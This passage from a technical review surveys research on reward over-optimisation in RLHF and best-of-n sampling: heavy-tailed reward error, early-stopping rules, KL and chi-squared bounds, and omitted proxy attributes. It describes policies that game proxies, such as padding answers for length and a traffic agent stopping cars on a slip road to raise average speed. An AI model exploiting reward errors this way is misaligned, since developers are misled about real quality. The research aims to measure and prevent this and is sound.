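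That share probably overstates the danger. In most cases where Llama 3 wrote the answers, the scores had a longer tail on the low side, so part of the extra variance among wrong answers came from answers with very low scores, which are never selected. The crossover can also be too distant to reach. On one set of problems answered by Pythia 12B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave correct answers a mean of 0.29 and a variance of 42, and wrong answers a mean of −6.1 and a variance of 48. Those averages put n* above 10⁴⁰.

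Yano and colleagues also used the crossover to build a rule for when to stop sampling. At deployment nobody knows which answers are correct, so the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores collected so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. Sampling stops once there are at least 32 samples, the distribution with the lower mean has the wider spread, and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of samples drawn. The next table shows results for four of the reward models with a budget of 8,192 samples. "Declining problems" are those on which they identified reward hacking.

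| Reward model | All problems: full budget → early stopping | Declining problems: peak with no stopping | Declining problems: full budget → early stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% → 37.3% | 16.3% | 3.7% → 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5% → 37.6% | 26.1% | 17.9% → 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Skywork 8B | 39.5% → 39.4% | 16.2% | 4.9% → 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Allen Institute 8B | 34.3% → 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% → 11.6% | 32.0% |

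Average accuracy over all problems was still rising slowly at 8,192 samples for all four models, even though accuracy fell steeply on some problems. The rule saved a good deal of computation with almost no loss of accuracy. On the declining problems, though, it recovered only a quarter to a half of the accuracy that full sampling had lost. One likely reason is that n* can lie well beyond the true peak, as in the second worked example.

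The rule can also stop sampling too early. If wrong answers have the higher mean score and correct answers the wider spread, accuracy would recover with more samples, but the rule misidentifies the two groups and stops. Yano and colleagues found this pattern in 1.4% of cases. Requiring a gap of at least 1 between the two means cut this to 0.4% and kept most of the cases in which stopping helps. They leave open how the rule would perform on tasks without a correct answer, where scores may not fall into two groups.

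### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

Reinforcement learning can raise the probability of an output directly, so it can exploit a rare high score without relying on chance to sample it. The KL divergence this requires depends on the tail of the reward error.

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(cx) · P(error > x) grows without limit for every positive c. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any target for average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

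Suppose that under the reference policy the probability of a proxy reward above t is t⁻². Rewards above one million then have probability p = 10⁻¹². A new policy raises this probability to q = 0.001 and leaves everything else in proportion. Its average proxy reward exceeds 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. Its KL divergence is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

A more extreme policy achieves a higher average proxy reward with a smaller KL divergence. If the policy places a probability of one in a million on rewards above 10¹², its average proxy reward is over a million, at a KL divergence of 0.00004 nats.

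With an exponential tail, the same trick requires a large KL divergence from the reference policy. If the reference probability of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, rewards above one million have probability e^(−1,000,000), and raising this to 0.001 adds about 1,000 nats of divergence. That is roughly one nat for each unit of expected reward gained. For either tail, raising the probability of a reward above t from p to q adds about q log(1/p) nats and increases expected reward by at least about qt. For the exponential tail, log(1/p) equals t, so the divergence and the gain grow in proportion. For the power tail, log(1/p) is only 2 log t, which becomes negligible relative to t as t grows.

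Gold reward barely rises in the process. Kwa and colleagues prove that if gold reward is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference level as the KL divergence approaches zero. If gold reward is normally distributed, its average can change by at most σ√(2KL), which is 0.2 standard deviations at 0.02 nats. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the outcome in which proxy reward grows without limit while gold reward is no better than before optimisation. Their result about gold reward does not require the error to be independent of quality.

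The usual training objective, proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, has no maximum under these conditions. The tilted policy doesn't exist either, because its normalising constant Z(x) is infinite. A KL penalty alone therefore cannot guarantee a good outcome.

But the theorem shows only that such policies exist, not that training would find them. In the example above, training would first have to sample outputs that the reference policy produces once in a trillion draws. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow, in which case gold reward might grow too.

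An earlier online post on the same results, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, points out that such a policy would be hard to recognise from its outputs, because it almost always behaves like the reference policy. A commenter replied that training can reinforce the rare outputs only if they occur, and that anyone watching would then notice such enormous rewards. The post's author accepted the point and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but remained concerned about future training methods in which people cannot inspect the rewards.

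The theorem's heavy-tail condition also cannot strictly hold for a language model with a limited output length. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards are bounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a tail as heavy in practice if the rewards become large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their range.

### Why light tails help, and why independence matters

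With light-tailed error, the outcome can be the opposite. Tilting multiplies each output's probability by exp(proxy/β), which equals exp(gold/β) · exp(error/β). If the error is independent of gold reward, the second factor does not affect the distribution of gold rewards. Gold reward therefore rises exactly as much as it would if the proxy had no error, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues conclude that as β approaches zero, gold reward under the tilted policy grows without limit, provided gold rewards have no upper bound.

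Their definition counts exponential tails as light, but the theorem as stated does not hold for them. If the error has an exponential tail, the tilted policy does not exist when β is below a fixed value. The result requires tails that fall faster than every exponential, as those of a normal distribution do.

The effect of the tail is easier to see in a simpler form of optimisation, where a developer keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and the error is independent of gold reward. If the error is standard normal and the threshold is 10, an output with a gold reward of 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as one with a gold reward of 0. If the probability of an error above t instead falls as t⁻² and the threshold is 1,000, the better output is only 0.2% more likely to pass. With such a heavy tail, selection at high thresholds barely favours better outputs, so average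 gold reward falls back towards its value before selection as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues prove the limits for both light and heavy tails under slightly stronger conditions on the tails.

They also simulated best-of-n with independent gold reward and error, for n up to 65,536. Gold reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, except where the error's variance was infinite. With normal error, gold reward rose throughout. With lognormal or Student's t error, which are heavy-tailed, it rose and then declined in all six combinations tested. In five of them, the decline began at around n = 100 to 1,000. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, gold reward never rose noticeably above zero.

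Heavy-tailed error can thus make gold reward rise and then fall even when the error is independent of quality. Whatever the tails, though, gold reward can fall below the reference level only if the error depends on quality, as it does when the error varies more among wrong answers than among right ones.

The safety of light tails also depends on the error being independent of gold reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which gold reward is standard normal and the error is zero for every output with a gold reward below −1 or above 1. For outputs in between, the error is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The error therefore has light tails and averages zero at every level of gold reward. But the highest proxy rewards come overwhelmingly from the middle group, so the average gold reward of outputs that pass a proxy threshold stays bounded however high the threshold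 is. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average as zero, but it is actually 1, because outputs at the upper edge of the middle group need a slightly smaller error to pass. The example still shows that an unbiased, light-tailed error does not guarantee that average gold reward grows without bound.

If gold reward is also heavy-tailed, the KL divergence constrains almost nothing, and gold reward could end up at any value. In the online discussion, the post's author added that, under independence and threshold selection, the outcome depends on whether the reward error or gold reward has the heavier tail, unless the two tails are very similar. This matches Yano and colleagues' account of competition between correct and wrong answers.

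Kwa and colleagues also produced the effect in a PPO run. They treated a reward model based on Pythia 1B as the gold reward and added a heavy-tailed bonus for the number of times the word "the" appeared. The training code adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target. Midway through, the policy wrote reasonable text that overused "the". Later its outputs consisted largely of that word, and proxy reward passed one billion. The run shows that PPO can find a heavy-tailed reward when it can be reached gradually from ordinary text. The team had designed the reward to be reachable in this way, though, and notes that capping the rewards would have prevented the outcome.

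### The tails of real reward models

Whether this happens in ordinary RLHF depends on the tails of actual reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat.

The Pythia scores looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on the Llama texts did too, but with a longer tail on the low side. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier could have come from a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama texts, since a chat model is a far more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

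Sampling can't reach far into a tail, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs with a method developed for attacking language models. The highest-scoring input they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Best-of-n at the same divergence would use over a million samples and gain far more.

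This evidence suggests light tails, but it covers only two reward models and a small part of the possible inputs. A sample of 16,000 is too small to measure how scores behave beyond the top one in 16,000, and a search could cover more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences. The measurements also describe the tail of the proxy reward, not of its error. The error could be heavy-tailed while the proxy is light-tailed only if gold reward cancelled the error's extremes, which Kwa and colleagues consider unlikely.

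If the two models are typical, heavy tails don't explain why gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues attribute that fall to dependence between error and quality: outputs with very high error may have features that raise the proxy reward and lower the gold reward. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too.

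Future rewards might have heavy tails. The online post lists financial returns, physics simulator bugs that agents exploit to score thousands of times above normal, and a judge that a policy persuades to give an enormous score. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. For instance, capping a trading agent's reward removes its incentive to account for the size of very large gains and losses.

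### How many turning points there can be

Several of these arguments give a single rise and fall, a shape that Khalaf and colleagues claim is general. They rank outputs by proxy reward, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and treat gold reward as a function r(u) of rank. Their theorem states that for any bounded, non-negative r, average gold reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n increases. They claim the same for tilting and for other methods that shift probability smoothly towards higher ranks. The theorem's title refers to the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem also allows gold reward to improve steadily.

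The proof starts from the slope of average gold reward as optimisation increases, which is the average of r(u) times a factor that is negative at low ranks and positive at high ones. Because r is never negative, this product changes sign once. The proof then applies Karlin's theorem that averaging a function against distributions of this kind cannot add sign changes. But the theorem requires a fixed function, and the product here changes with the amount of optimisation because the factor does.

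The claim is in fact false for some bounded rewards. Take r(u) = 1 + sin(log(1 − u)), which lies between 0 and 2 but oscillates faster and faster towards the top of the ranking. Tilting by exp(λu) gives, for large λ, an average gold reward of approximately

1 − 0.52 sin(log λ + 0.30)

This expression keeps rising and falling as λ increases. Under best-of-n, average gold reward also keeps rising and falling as n increases. It is 0.50 at n = 1 and 0.40 at n = 2, climbs to about 1.52 near n = 82, and falls back to about 0.48 near n = 1,900.

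A weaker version of the claim does hold: if r(u) rises to a single peak and then falls, average gold reward has at most one turning point. For best-of-n, when r is smooth, integration by parts gives the slope with respect to n as

∫ r′(u) · (−log u) · uⁿ du

Suppose r peaks at rank v. Dividing the slope by vⁿ does not change its sign, and the integral then contains the factor (u/v)ⁿ. As n grows, this factor shrinks below the peak, where r′ is positive, and grows above it, where r′ is negative. The whole expression can therefore only decrease with n, so the slope can change from positive to negative but never back.

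Yano and colleagues' normal model meets this condition when scores are more spread out for wrong answers than for correct ones, because the chance of being correct then has a single peak as the score rises. Individual prompts may not meet it. In Gao and colleagues' riddle, for example, gold reward changed direction more than once. Averaging over many prompts may smooth out such irregularities, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so it needs to be checked in the data.

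Khalaf and colleagues list the same four shapes as Yano and colleagues, and distinguish them by whether gold reward rises or falls with rank at the bottom and top of the ranking. The slope at the bottom is a poor guide for best-of-n, because n starts at 1 and even a single draw can come from anywhere in the ranking. If gold reward peaks at a low rank, its average can fall as soon as n increases from 1 to 2, even though gold reward rises with rank at the very bottom.

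### Finding the turning point from gold scores

If there is one peak, a developer can look for the point where the slope is zero. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, does this in three steps. It takes a set of outputs with both proxy and gold scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and solves numerically for the setting at which the estimated slope of average gold reward is zero. For best-of-n, the equation is

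∫ r(u)(1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The method also applies to two gentler forms of selection. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a very large one gives ordinary best-of-n. With soft best-of-n, as with the tilted policy, the slope is zero when gold and proxy reward have zero covariance among the selected outputs. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples and keeps the best. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's at the same average proxy reward, so a developer can approximate different strengths of tilting without retraining the model.

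HedgeTune's main limitation is that it needs gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues propose collecting them once, from a strong language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for regular use. Any error this evaluator shares with the proxy will make HedgeTune place the turning point too late. A developer with these scores could also use the method from *WebGPT* to estimate gold reward directly for every n, which would show any second peak that a search for a zero slope might miss. HedgeTune is more useful for soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson because their settings vary continuously.

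Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach on data from Coste and colleagues, with 12,600 answers to each prompt and a larger reward model as the gold evaluator. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where gold reward rose and then fell, tuning n found the peak for best-of-n, and tuning λ kept soft best-of-n at its peak gold reward even when n was large. If a proxy conflicts with gold reward throughout, the best λ is zero, which leaves the reference policy unchanged.

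## Reward models judging unfamiliar outputs

Gold reward can fall below its starting level only if the reward model's errors depend on quality, so that it overrates worse outputs by more. Researchers' most common explanation for such errors is that the reward model's training data contain few outputs like those an optimised policy produces. Wang and colleagues say that high scores correspond to real quality early in training, but that strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that the data barely represent, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Coverage means how well the data represent the policy's outputs.

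### Answer length, from useful cue to exploited feature

Gao and colleagues saw an example of this problem in other experiments with InstructGPT prompts, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

Suppose an answer's gold reward is x − x²/6, where x is its length in hundreds of words. Gold reward then rises with length up to 300 words and falls after that. Suppose also that every answer in the training comparisons has either 100 or 200 words. The longer answers have a gold reward 0.5 higher, so a reward model that adds 0.5 for every hundred words predicts the comparisons as well as the gold reward would.

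| Length in words | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 300 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| 400 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 600 | 0.00 | 3.33 |

Tests on answers of 100 and 200 words cannot distinguish the straight line from the curve. A policy whose answers grow to 600 words gets the highest proxy reward in the table and the lowest gold reward. This is an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, because the relation between length and quality changes outside the range of the data.

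Length can also mislead a reward model within that range. Suppose that people value information and that informative answers tend to be longer. The reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy can then raise its reward by padding. A padded answer of 200 words has an ordinary length but contains no more information than the 100-word version. This failure is causal, because informativeness made answers both longer and better, while length itself did not improve them. In their survey, Wang and colleagues similarly describe verbosity as a trait that correlates with high scores without causing success and is easier to produce than better reasoning.

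Harmless padding raises the proxy reward without changing gold reward, so Gao and colleagues expect causal failures to look much like selection on noise. Gold reward falls only if the padding annoys readers or displaces something useful. Extrapolating beyond 300 words, by contrast, lowers gold reward directly.

The two errors also need different corrections. Adding 600-word answers to the comparisons would fix the extrapolation error, but fixing the causal error requires pairs in which the longer answer isn't more informative, such as a padded answer and a concise one with the same content. The causal error should also affect best-of-n less than reinforcement learning, because best-of-n chooses among the reference policy's own answers, where longer ones still tend to be more informative, while reinforcement learning can teach a policy to pad.

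In practice the two failures overlap. A padded answer has a common length and a common amount of information, but natural answers rarely combine the two, so the reward model has little data on such answers. Length does not fully explain over-optimisation, since the decline that Rafailov and colleagues found in summarisation persisted after they corrected for length.

### What β may be measuring

Gao and colleagues expect extremal failures to account for most of β, the coefficient that makes their reward curves turn down. On this reading, β falls smoothly as reward models get larger because larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar outputs.

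They did not test this interpretation separately. A test would have to vary how familiar the outputs are while holding other things fixed, or measure the proxies' errors on familiar and unfamiliar outputs separately. The trend in β can't show whether the interpretation is right, because proxies of every size learned from the same comparisons, so the coefficient must reflect both how well each proxy fits those data and how it extrapolates from them.

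### How much the error can grow

A short calculation limits how far poor coverage can raise the average error. Let e be the proxy reward minus the gold reward for an output, and let w be the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), which is how many times likelier the optimised policy makes that output. The average size of the error under the optimised policy equals the average of w·|e| under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values:

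average |e| under π ≤ √(average of w² under π₀) · √(average of e² under π₀)

The right-hand factor is the root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs, which a developer with gold scores could estimate before any optimisation. The left-hand factor depends only on how the policy has changed from the reference policy. Because w averages 1 under the reference policy, the average of w² is 1 + χ². Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance equal to the average of (w − 1)².

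For best-of-n, w is n·u^(n−1) for an output at rank u, so

1 + χ² = ∫ n²u^(2n−2) du = n²/(2n − 1)

For large n this is about n/2, and the limit on the average error grows like √n.

Suppose proxy rewards follow a standard normal distribution under the reference policy, and the root-mean-square error there is 0.05. This proxy is excellent by ordinary standards, because its correlation with the gold reward must be at least 0.998. The gain in gold reward is at least the gain in proxy reward minus both the largest possible average error after selection and 0.05 for possible error in the starting average. The columns are rounded separately.

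| n | Gain in proxy reward | Largest average error after selection | Guaranteed gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.11 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.35 | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.12 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.54 | 0.27 |

The guaranteed gain peaks at about 2.2 near n = 300 and reaches zero a little before n = 12,000. It has the shape of an over-optimisation curve, but it is a worst-case guarantee rather than a forecast. No single reward model would follow it, because the most damaging pattern of errors differs at each n. At n = 10,000, that pattern puts nearly all the error on the top few outputs in every ten thousand, which the proxy overrates by as much as 7. The same proxy would lose less than 0.01 at n = 10. If the errors were instead independent normal noise with the same root-mean-square size, the gain at n = 10,000 would be 3.84. Between these extremes, the gain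 depends on the tail of the error distribution.

Gao and colleagues' best-of-n results were much milder than the worst case. Between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, the limit on the average error grows by a factor of 7.7, while the βd² term in their formula, which describes the downward bend, grows by a factor of only 1.7. The formula predicted the gold scores well over that range.

The inequality also shows why a small KL divergence is weak protection against reward-model error. The policy in the earlier heavy-tail example has a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats, but its 1 + χ² is about a million, so its average error could be a thousand times the root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs. Some researchers therefore penalise χ² instead of KL.

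### The best that best-of-n can guarantee

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well best-of-n can do when the only thing known about the reward model is ε, its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs. They compare its gold reward with that of any better policy one might hope to match. Let C be the value of 1 + χ² for that better policy, and let R be the highest possible reward. Up to a constant factor, and once n is large enough relative to C, best-of-n falls short by at most

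R · C · log(R/ε) / n + ε√n

A larger batch is more likely to contain an output as good as the better policy's, so the term with n in the denominator shrinks. It also contains more of the rare outputs on which the reward model may be badly wrong, so the √n term grows. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the shortfall grows like ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so a sharper proof could not remove the √n term.

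Balancing the two parts gives an n proportional to ε^(−2/3) and a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms. The theoretical limit for any method is proportional to ε. Cutting the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would therefore shrink that limit by a factor of 1,000, but would shrink the shortfall in best-of-n's guarantee by a factor of only 100. This happens because n sets both the number of candidates and how far selection moves away from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues propose a selection rule with a χ² penalty that separates these two effects.

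Best-of-n comes close to the theoretical limit when the better policy makes no output vastly more likely than the reference policy does. This condition holds for questions with checkable answers if the reference policy often gets them right. For example, if 5% of its outputs are correct, a policy that keeps only the correct ones makes each of them 20 times as likely.

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n with four reward models, drawing 20,000 responses to each prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini generated the answers. Best-of-8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than the reference policy with the smallest reward model (1.4 billion parameters) and 13.1% more accurate with the largest (7 billion). The difference could come from a larger ε for the smallest reward model or from errors concentrated among its highest scores. They warn that mean squared error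 may not be the tightest measure of reward-model error, in which case their limits are too pessimistic.

### Proxies that omit something people value

Optimising a proxy can also make true reward rise and then fall when the proxy was not learned from data. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a world with several attributes that people want more of, where limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and an optimiser keeps increasing its value as far as the resources allow.

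Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality, and 7 units each of diversity and well-being.

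| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, giving up a little diversity frees enough resources to gain seven times as much revenue, so the trade is worthwhile. The ratio falls until it reaches one to one, at 5 units of each. Beyond that point, the loss of diversity outweighs any further gain in revenue, but the proxy reward doesn't include that loss.

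Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum, because otherwise the optimiser could still reduce it to gain more proxy reward. They also give two conditions under which the true value can end up below any chosen level. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and the second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition holds if each attribute has diminishing returns relative to the resources it uses, and both benefits and resource use add up across attributes.

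The result depends on the omitted attributes competing with the rewarded ones for resources. If the optimiser could hold the omitted attributes constant, a suitable proxy would match the true value exactly and over-optimisation would disappear. In a written answer, the scarce resources may be space and the reader's attention. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy fits this description, since its answers became less concise and less accurate as they became more complete.

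Gao and colleagues compare an extremal failure to a model in which the proxy reward omits a relevant feature, because a reward model that fails on unfamiliar outputs may be failing to use such a feature. But an omitted feature causes errors on familiar outputs too. Collecting comparisons of the optimised policy's outputs would correct the problem only if annotators noticed the missing quality and the reward model could represent it.

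### The geometry of the available policies

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the decline in true reward by the shape of the set of policies. The paper uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and earns a reward for each choice. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the true and proxy rewards stay fixed.

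A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The attainable frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Inside the polytope, the policy can move straight in the proxy reward's direction, which raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90° apart. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along the face to keep raising the proxy reward, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

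The simplest case has one state and three activities, A, B and C, with proxy rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. An agent that divides its time equally averages 1 on both rewards. The fastest way to raise the proxy reward is to move time from C to A. When no time is left in C, the agent spends two thirds of its time on A and one third on B, which gives a proxy reward of 1.67 and a true reward of 1.33. After that, the agent can raise the proxy reward only by moving time from B to A, so the true reward falls back to 1 as the proxy reward rises to 2.

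The proxy's error for each activity stays the same throughout. True reward falls because the agent runs out of harmless trades, just as the policy in the three-output example ran out of mediocre outputs to replace. A decline alone therefore does not prove that the reward model was scoring unfamiliar outputs.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common the decline is in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated processes with up to 512 states. In each world they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That share depends on how they chose the worlds and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often language models would show a decline. Agents that gave less weight to future reward had smaller drops.

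The geometry also suggests a rule for when to stop. If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, a step is certain to help only when its direction is within 90° − θ of the proxy's. In the example with three activities, the rewards are 60° apart after subtracting each one's average, so the safe range is 30°. The first move is exactly in the proxy's direction, but the slide along the face is 60° away from it, so an agent following this rule would stop before the slide, at the peak of 1.33. The rule can stop the agent too early when the proxy is more accurate than assumed. If the true reward had been identical to the proxy, the agent would have stopped at 1.67 out of a possible 2.

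Karwowski and colleagues prove that early stopping can avoid the decline in true reward in their setting. In their experiments it prevented every drop, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. Using early stopping on a language model would require a reliable upper bound on the angle between the reward model and what people want, and measuring that angle is about as hard as measuring the reward model's error.

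### Abrupt changes as agents become more capable

The formulas fitted to language models describe a smooth decline in true reward, but in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that it can also drop suddenly. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave a goal the wrong weight, some used a different measure of the same goal, and some measured it in too small an area. They then trained agents of different sizes, the largest with between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

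True reward dropped under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it came with a sudden change in behaviour. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a busy motorway. The true goal was to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road so the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because some cars never arrived.

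Pan and colleagues also varied other aspects of capability. In the Atari game, longer training under a proxy that barely penalised jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In a traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. The failures occurred even though the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation in most of their tasks.

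These experiments use a fixed, hand-written proxy, and most of them compare separately trained agents of different sizes. One agent's curve can be smooth during training even if there is a jump between one agent size and the next. Gao and colleagues also found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for their two policy sizes. One possible reason for the difference is that the smaller agents failed to find the strategy of parking on the slip road, while even a small language model can write a longer answer. Averaging over thousands of prompts could also hide abrupt changes on individual ones. Either way, a developer can't safely assume that a curve fitted to weaker policies will predict how a stronger one behaves.

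### Looking for the error on the policy's own outputs

If poor coverage causes the decline, reward-model errors should grow as the policy's outputs become less familiar. Some earlier results fit this prediction. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model agreed with raters less often on the optimised policy's summaries, and Mahmoud and colleagues' training judge gave more undeserved credit as training went on.

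Poor coverage would produce such results, but so would omitted features and selection on noise. Mahmoud and colleagues' judge had also never been trained on comparisons for the task, so drift away from such comparisons can't explain its mistakes. A more specific test would check whether, among outputs with similar scores, the reward model is wrong more often about the unfamiliar ones.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, come closer to this by measuring how unfamiliar each output is. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers to GSM8K training problems. The network should make larger errors on answers unlike those, so they used the size of the error to measure unfamiliarity. They subtracted a multiple of it from the reward model's score and ran best-of-n with up to 512 answers from Llama 3.2 3B. If unfamiliar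 answers caused the decline, the penalty should reduce it.

The table gives peak accuracy over all values of n, followed by accuracy at n = 512. MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of difficult reasoning tasks from other fields. The network had no training on either.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
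| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty cut the decline from 7.7 points to 1.5 on GSM8K, by about half on BIG-Bench Hard and by less than a quarter on MATH-500. The kind of representation also mattered. When Yu and colleagues had the network reproduce the output of a randomly initialised network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

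The reward model ranked one wrong answer near the top of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The problem said that Sarah did 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and that Raymond did half as much as Sarah. It asked for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The answer worked through numbered steps but halved David's amount instead of Sarah's, so it gave 50 pounds instead of 100. On a different problem, the penalty moved a short correct answer from 976th to first.

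These results support the coverage explanation, but they have another possible explanation. Choosing the most familiar answer without consulting the reward model gave 80.3% on GSM8K at n = 512 (bottom row of the table), which is higher than the reward model alone scored at any n. Familiarity evidently predicts correctness by itself, perhaps because a model's typical answers to easy problems are usually right. The penalty could therefore help even if the reward model were just as accurate on unfamiliar answers as on familiar ones. Formatting may also contribute. The wrong laundry answer left out the required format for the final number, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why it looked unfamiliar.

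Their measure also describes how typical an answer is of the policy, because they used the policy's own answers as a convenient substitute for the reward model's training data. The two may differ, since an answer that is rare for Llama might be common in the training data, or vice versa. A closer test of coverage would measure familiarity against the comparisons the reward model was trained on and report the reward model's error at each level of familiarity, with the proxy score held fixed.

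## Limiting drift from the reference policy

If reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar outputs, an obvious precaution is to keep the policy close to the reference policy, whose outputs usually supply the training comparisons. The KL penalty is the usual way to do this. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as widely used, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls it the industry standard. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still includes it in its diagram of RLHF. These sources show what researchers consider normal, but are weak evidence of what AI companies do in their own training runs.

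### The penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by running PPO at several penalty strengths, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward depended only on the KL divergence a run had reached. A stronger penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, but didn't raise or move the peak. They therefore likened the penalty to early stopping.

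In the three-output example, a penalty with β at 2/3 keeps the tilted policy close to the peak in gold reward, while β at 1/3 lets gold reward fall below its starting level. The penalty prevents the decline only if β is large enough to keep the policy from passing the peak.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at any given KL divergence. This is expected, because the penalty discourages changes that earn no reward, such as arbitrary choices of wording. But the gold reward at a given KL divergence did not rise, so the gap between the two rewards widened. If the proxy's error had been independent normal noise, part of the increase would have appeared in the gold reward too. The penalised policies were probably exploiting the proxy's errors more efficiently.

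Even in the runs without a penalty, PPO discouraged each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy. This slowed the divergence from the reference policy but didn't limit the total distance travelled. Gao and colleagues didn't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. They also had some evidence that their result might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

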